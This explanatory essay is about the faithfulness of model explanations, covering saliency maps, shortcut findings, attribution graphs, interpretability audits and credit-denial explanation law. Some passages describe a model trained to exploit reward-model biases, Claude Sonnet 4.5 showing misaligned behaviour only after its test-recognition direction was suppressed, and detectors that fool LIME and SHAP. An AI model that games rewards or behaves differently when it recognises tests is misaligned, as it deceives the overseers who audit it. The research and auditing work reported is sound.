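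These figures come from a set of images in which two-thirds of the classifier's labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool it. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and reweighted the rest to match their usual frequencies, people shown similar images did best on dog breeds, scoring 82.9% against 81.1% for the classifier alone with a confidence cut-off. The best kind of explanation therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong and why.

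They also report correlations of only −0.12 to 0.22 between people's accuracy and three automatic scores for the maps. But all three scores compare a map with a hand-drawn box around the object, which doesn't test faithfulness. The correlations cover two methods and two datasets, and only about two people judged each image with each kind of map. If people's true accuracy averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 25 points across images, even a score that predicted it perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with accuracy measured from two people per image.

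### Help from a false explanation

On ordinary ImageNet photos, people using any of the three kinds of heat map did 6 to 8 percentage points better than the classifier alone. One of those maps came from the program that ignores the classifier, so it could be faithful only by accident. Nguyen and colleagues note that people using this map rejected labels more often, which is the right decision when the classifier is wrong.

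Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights help people even though they are not faithful. They argue that any correlation between how convincing an explanation looks and whether the model is right will improve people's decisions.

The experiments on huskies, leaves and foxes would have exposed this system, because participants had no maps during the tests. But a false explanation can pass that kind of test. Suppose a classifier relies on a hospital's tag, and nearly every X-ray with the tag also has an arrow on it. People shown maps that always highlight the arrow would learn to expect a disease diagnosis whenever they see an arrow. They would then predict the classifier's output almost perfectly, even though they were wrong about what it uses.

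Whether a debugger needs a faithful explanation depends on what she uses it for. Suppose a method highlights punctuation when the model is wrong and content words when it is right, regardless of which words the model used. The highlights would help her choose which predictions to send to a person for checking, though a red light next to each wrong prediction would work as well. They would not help her find a model that is right for the wrong reasons, because she would see reassuring content words next to every correct prediction.

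To fix the model, she needs to know the true cause of its prediction. If she believes the map and deletes the arrows from the training images, the retrained model will still rely on the tag. She can avoid this mistake by covering the arrow first. If the prediction doesn't change, she knows to look for something else, and the tag is nearby. An unfaithful map can therefore give her a starting point, but she needs to test it before acting on it.

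### Faults found in real models

The best-known real case of this kind comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photos that researchers had used for years. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

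The network's LRP heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner of some photos. About a fifth of the horse photos had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed when setting up the benchmark.

To confirm the finding, the team edited the tag out of a horse photo, and the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. They added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. LRP does badly on the model randomization test, so a standard based on that test would have excluded the method that found this fault.

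The deep network also had a fault. It accepted only square images, so the team had padded other photos by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photos, this usually produced a strip of plain blue, which the network had learned to use. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing the fault. They found it only when a program grouped the maps by similarity, much as Idahl and colleagues later suggested. They confirmed it by padding the photos differently, which had a strong effect on the network's output.

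In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied classifiers that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They trained models the same way as several published ones. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from journal figures and websites, while the others came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore succeed by recognising where an image came from.

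The team had two reasons to suspect shortcuts even without saliency maps. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, they had reasoned beforehand that scarce data on a new disease would make shortcuts likely. The models then lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

The maps helped identify the shortcuts. They often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image. To test the letters' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between X-rays with and without COVID-19. This shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the models used the patient's position.

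Testing on data from other hospitals wouldn't have exposed every shortcut, because some work there too. The difference in patients' positions, for example, appeared in both of the study's datasets. A model that relied on it could do well at a new hospital while making little use of signs of the disease.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also found highlights on annotations, heart monitor wires and breathing tubes, and calls them possible shortcuts. "Possible" is the right word without an intervention to test whether the model relies on these features. Sicker patients are more likely to have tubes, and a map might highlight a tube because it crosses a diseased part of the lung.

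These cases show that attribution can help find faults nobody planted, but not how often it will. If ten teams publish faults they found with heat maps, there may have been 20 searches or 2,000. A team that looks through maps for a week and finds nothing has little to publish, and it usually can't tell whether the model was sound or the maps missed the fault. The aeroplane case is a rare exception because the same researchers who missed the fault when searching by hand later found it, and they reported both the miss and the discovery.

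### Attribution inside language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic applied a newer kind of attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The method produces an attribution graph, which traces an output back through steps inside the model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains that the researchers trace these steps in a replacement model. To build it, they train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers that process information at each word. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, many with a readable meaning. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a feature can contribute directly to later layers, so the graph is less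 likely to show the same idea as a separate node in each layer.

One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which together with features for "capital" lead to "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it was using the intermediate step through "Texas".

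Some interventions are weaker tests. Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. An engineer has the same problem if she tests a heat map by covering the same patch that produced it. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

They also studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features for the reward models' biases contributed to this answer, but ordinary recipe features contributed more. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An engineer who saw only that result might think she had found the whole cause, but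 the graph would show her that the recipe features still supported "chocolate".

A graph can also be wrong about the real model. The replacement model doesn't imitate the real one perfectly, and the method copies the real model's attention patterns, which move information between words, without explaining them. Some of the indirect effects in a graph may not exist in the real model, a problem the researchers call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". They add that their published examples are a biased sample of successes.

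For these reasons, they warn against relying on the method for safety audits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and the method would find such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. (The real detection rate is unknown, since insight into a quarter of prompts is not the same as finding a quarter of dangerous goals.)

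Other groups have taken up the approach. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses it to study how models represent different languages, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training transcoders and drawing the graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* aims to automate reading the graphs, but its evidence so far comes from short factual prompts on one small model. This uptake shows that researchers want the tool, but it doesn't measure how many faults they find by using it.

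### Judging a method by a task

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should judge methods by what people can do with them. Nanda (2025) presented the argument in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, like the one that supplied the GPT-2 features in Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests. The team made the autoencoders' reconstructions of a model's activity more accurate but didn't know how accurate they had to be for any particular purpose. Anyone who sets a cut-off on a faithfulness metric faces the same difficulty.

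The team learned more when they tried to use the features. They had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did, however, help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, including a hidden goal. The team advises using them for exploration and switching to simpler methods once there is a definite hypothesis to test. Lindsey and colleagues similarly expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it.

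Google DeepMind's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it was better at recognising them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They only partly understood the model, and this simple method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

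But even when an intervention succeeds, subtracting a direction might cause some bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Drawing a black box over the hospital's tag carries the same risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. An auditor who wants to report the 8% as the model's natural behaviour needs to know something about how the intervention worked, so faithfulness still matters to some extent.

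A good score on a practical task can also be misleading. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that lies without making such statements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues more generally that researchers who work towards a task score will stop trying to understand the model.

Whether faithfulness scores predict usefulness depends on the task. In one experiment that Google DeepMind recommends as an example to follow, researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The colleagues could succeed only by learning something true about the model. Because the researchers knew the goal was there, they could count every failed search.

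## What changes when an explanation must justify a decision

An engineer who doubts an explanation can change the input and run the model again. Someone who has been refused a loan usually can't, because she has no access to the bank's model. If the refusal letter gives the wrong reason, she may spend a year paying down a balance that had little to do with the decision, or overlook an error in her credit record.

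Even correct advice can mislead a loan applicant. Some lenders might send her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed application that the model would accept. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that this doesn't show her how the model treats similar applications. The paper proposes adding a card that states when the advice holds. In its loan example, the advice holds only while the applicant doesn't open a checking account and has more than 100 German marks in savings.

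### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice that either states its principal reasons or tells her she can ask for them. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history that gives a recent change of job as an example of a reason worth knowing.

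*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rules, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored and may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if she can't see how it relates to the decision. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but it thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

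This is a legal requirement of faithfulness, but it doesn't specify a metric, a cut-off or a single method. The CFPB gives two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scorecard. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

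The two methods can name different reasons. In this invented example, higher scores are better:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Use of available credit | 30 | 45 | 55 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 10 points short on payment history and 15 short on use of credit. Compared with everyone, she is 30 points short on payment history and 25 short on use of credit. A notice with one reason would name use of credit under the first comparison and payment history under the second. The model is a simple scorecard of the kind Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, so using an interpretable model doesn't remove the need to choose a comparison group.

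The CFPB had also issued two circulars on these notices. In the 2022 circular, it confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons, and in the 2023 circular, it covered the use of its sample forms. In May 2025 it withdrew both, along with more than 50 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and described such guidance as generally non-binding.

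In April 2026 the CFPB amended the regulation itself. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule ended liability for policies that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. It also changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the official interpretation still stands. But enforcement may be weaker, because the CFPB announced in 2025 that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require.

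### Selecting reasons with Shapley values

Both of the CFPB's methods assume that every factor has its own score. In a model with interactions, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so a lender needs a way to divide the joint effects. Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed one in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

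The bank first chooses a reference, the profile of someone the model would approve. It then calculates the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default) between the applicant and the reference. Shapley values divide this difference among the factors, and the factors with the largest shares become the reasons.

Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated credit card applications with ten features, using a neural network that refused anyone with a default probability above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. The length of her credit history accounted for 59% of the gap and her recent credit inquiries for 36%, so these would be the reasons in her notice.

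The researchers also group features that measure nearly the same thing. For another applicant, three overlapping measures of missed payments had shares of 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, while length of credit history had 1.57. Without grouping, a notice with two reasons would have listed missed payments twice. After grouping, missed payments had 4.48 and credit history 1.79, so the notice would list both.

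### The choice of reference

The first applicant only just failed. The cut-off probability of 25% corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and hers were −0.88, so she missed it by 0.22. The reference was 3.24 away from her, nearly 15 times as far. Most of the gap that the Shapley values divided therefore separates a borderline applicant from an excellent one, and doesn't explain why the bank refused her.

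Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval boundary, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where she fell short. The CFPB's first method also compares her with people who only just passed. Their argument about the notice's purpose is convincing, but it doesn't make other references illegal, since the CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

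The procedure works with any reference, and Nair and colleagues discuss the nearest point on the boundary as one option. They warn that the boundary is an estimate and that a bank may find it hard to justify using a different reference for each customer.

Many possible references lie near the boundary, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice among them matters. (Sudjianto is also a co-author of the Wells Fargo procedure.) They simulated credit records, trained a model on them and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them most like the applicant. They repeated the experiment five times.

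Changing the reference changed the main reason for refusal for 32% of applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults, changed it for only about 7%.

The applicant with one of the largest changes had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her available credit. These are the contributions to her score gap:

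| Factor | Compared with random passers | Compared with similar passers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Use of credit cards and similar accounts | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of their credit on average, so the applicant's use of credit didn't stand out, but only 54% of them had ever missed a payment. Everyone in the similar group had missed one, and they used only 27% of their credit on average. Both columns correctly divide the gap, apart from rounding, so both would pass a test of whether the contributions add up, and the bank couldn't use that test to choose between them.

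The first column would also produce a strange notice. Its two largest contributions are missed payments and length of credit history, but this applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov designed the simulation so that a short history lowers the risk for people who use a lot of their credit, so her long history counted against her. Under the official interpretation, a lender doesn't have to say how a factor hurt the applicant. The notice could therefore say just "length of credit history", which would be faithful to the model, but she would almost certainly take it to mean that her history was too short.

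### Two factors that count only together

Shanklin and colleagues use an example with four factors to show that how a method treats interactions can also change the notice. A short credit history and high use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
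| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley value divides the joint effect of 4 equally, so a notice that gives two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the other factors would lower the log-odds more. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would not prompt her to check that entry.

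With only four factors, the bank could avoid the problem by naming them all, which is within the number the CFPB considers helpful. A real model may have many more factors, in which case the bank has to leave some out.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone wouldn't always work either. Suppose the model adds 4 if the applicant has a short history, high use of credit or both. If she has both, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give each factor 0 and the notice might mention neither. Shapley values would give each factor 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes don't settle how to treat interactions. Dividing joint effects among factors, as Shapley values do, avoids counting them twice, but it can hide the correction that would help the applicant most.

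The choice of reference can determine which reasons a notice gives. For the four factors in the table, suppose that the applicant's score is 3.5 above the approval cut-off. Someone identical to her except for low use of credit would score 4 lower and just pass. With that person as the reference, the Shapley value gives all 4 units to use of credit and none to the other factors. Someone identical except for a long credit history would also just pass, and with that reference all 4 units go to credit history. Averaging over both references gives each of these factors 2 units and the other two factors 0, so a notice with two reasons names the two that the original notice left out.

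Nair and colleagues mention comparing the applicant only with people who differ from her in ways she can change. This might be more helpful to her, because she can reduce her use of credit this month but can't quickly build a longer credit history. However, a bank that did this might break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. A notice may need to name different factors depending on whether it is meant to list everything that counted against her or to show her what to do next.

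### When the bank prefers one explanation

An engineer debugging her own model wants to find its faults, but a bank may have reasons to hide the faults in its model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated the attack that Sarpong and Commey describe. It uses a detector, similar to Hsia and colleagues', to recognize the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so that a discriminatory system does not discriminate on those inputs.

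The Wells Fargo procedure could be open to the same trick, because it also runs the model on artificial applications that mix two people's records. Suppose a model adds 4 to the log-odds of every woman and ignores recent inquiries. It refuses a woman with many inquiries, and the procedure uses a man with few as the reference. The detector recognises both mixtures of their records, and for those the system adds 4 for many inquiries instead of for being a woman.

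| Application | Score without the detector | Score with the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, many inquiries (real) | 4 | 4 |
| Woman, few inquiries (mixed) | 4 | 0 |
| Man, many inquiries (mixed) | 0 | 4 |
| Man, few inquiries (real) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value for gender | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value for inquiries | 0 | 4 |

With the detector, the notice gives inquiries as the reason. A faithfulness metric that replaces one factor at a time would use the same mixtures and give this explanation a perfect score. The trick works only if the detector can recognise the mixtures, which is harder when the bank changes related features together. An auditor could expose the trick without looking at any explanations, by comparing the model's decisions on real men and women with similar finances.

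A bank can also mislead applicants without tampering with the model. Shanklin and colleagues cite *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) for the concern that a provider can choose among conflicting explanations and present one that is hard to contest. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, a bank that computed both versions for every refusal could choose between two main reasons for about a third of applicants. It might prefer "missed payments" when it expects a complaint about how it assesses credit card use. Each notice would accurately describe factors the model scored, but the applicant would never see the alternative.

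### A fixed score or a fixed procedure

A minimum faithfulness score wouldn't stop a bank from choosing this way, since both explanations could pass. A rule that fixes the procedure would work better. Before refusing anyone, the bank would have to write down how it groups features, picks references and divides joint effects, and how many reasons it gives. If the procedure uses random samples, the bank would also have to fix the random seed, because otherwise it could rerun the calculation until it liked the result.

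An auditor could then rerun the procedure on the stored model for a sample of past refusals and check that it produces the notices the bank sent. She could also plant a known reason, as in the debugging experiments, by adding a large penalty for one factor to a copy of the model. If the penalty causes a refusal and the notice doesn't mention that factor, the procedure has failed to report that kind of reason.

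The bank could still choose a bad procedure, for example by trying 20 of them on last year's applications and adopting the one that mentions embarrassing factors least often. The auditor would therefore need to see which alternatives the bank considered and why it rejected them. Shanklin and colleagues similarly ask for a justification of each choice in a faithfulness test, not just a report of the result. A fixed procedure would also produce the misleading notice about a 24-year credit history whenever the case arose, unless it required the bank to say whether each factor counted for or against the applicant.

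A score is still useful within such a procedure. If the bank approximates the Shapley values, the auditor can require an error too small to change which reasons appear in the notice, just as the earlier rule based a bank's tolerance on the distance to the approval cut-off. Neither the score nor the procedure replaces a direct test for discrimination, because a bank with a detector can discriminate while following its published procedure exactly.

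### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

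Under the original Act, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a different chapter from the main duties for those systems, so the new dates alone don't establish when it applies.

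Article 86 doesn't specify a method, a metric or a minimum level of faithfulness. If a company follows the technical standards that the Act provides for, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. For high-risk systems, those requirements cover matters such as design, documentation and accuracy, but they don't include Article 86. Even if a future standard set a minimum faithfulness score, a bank whose system reached it could still fail to give a refused applicant a clear and meaningful explanation.
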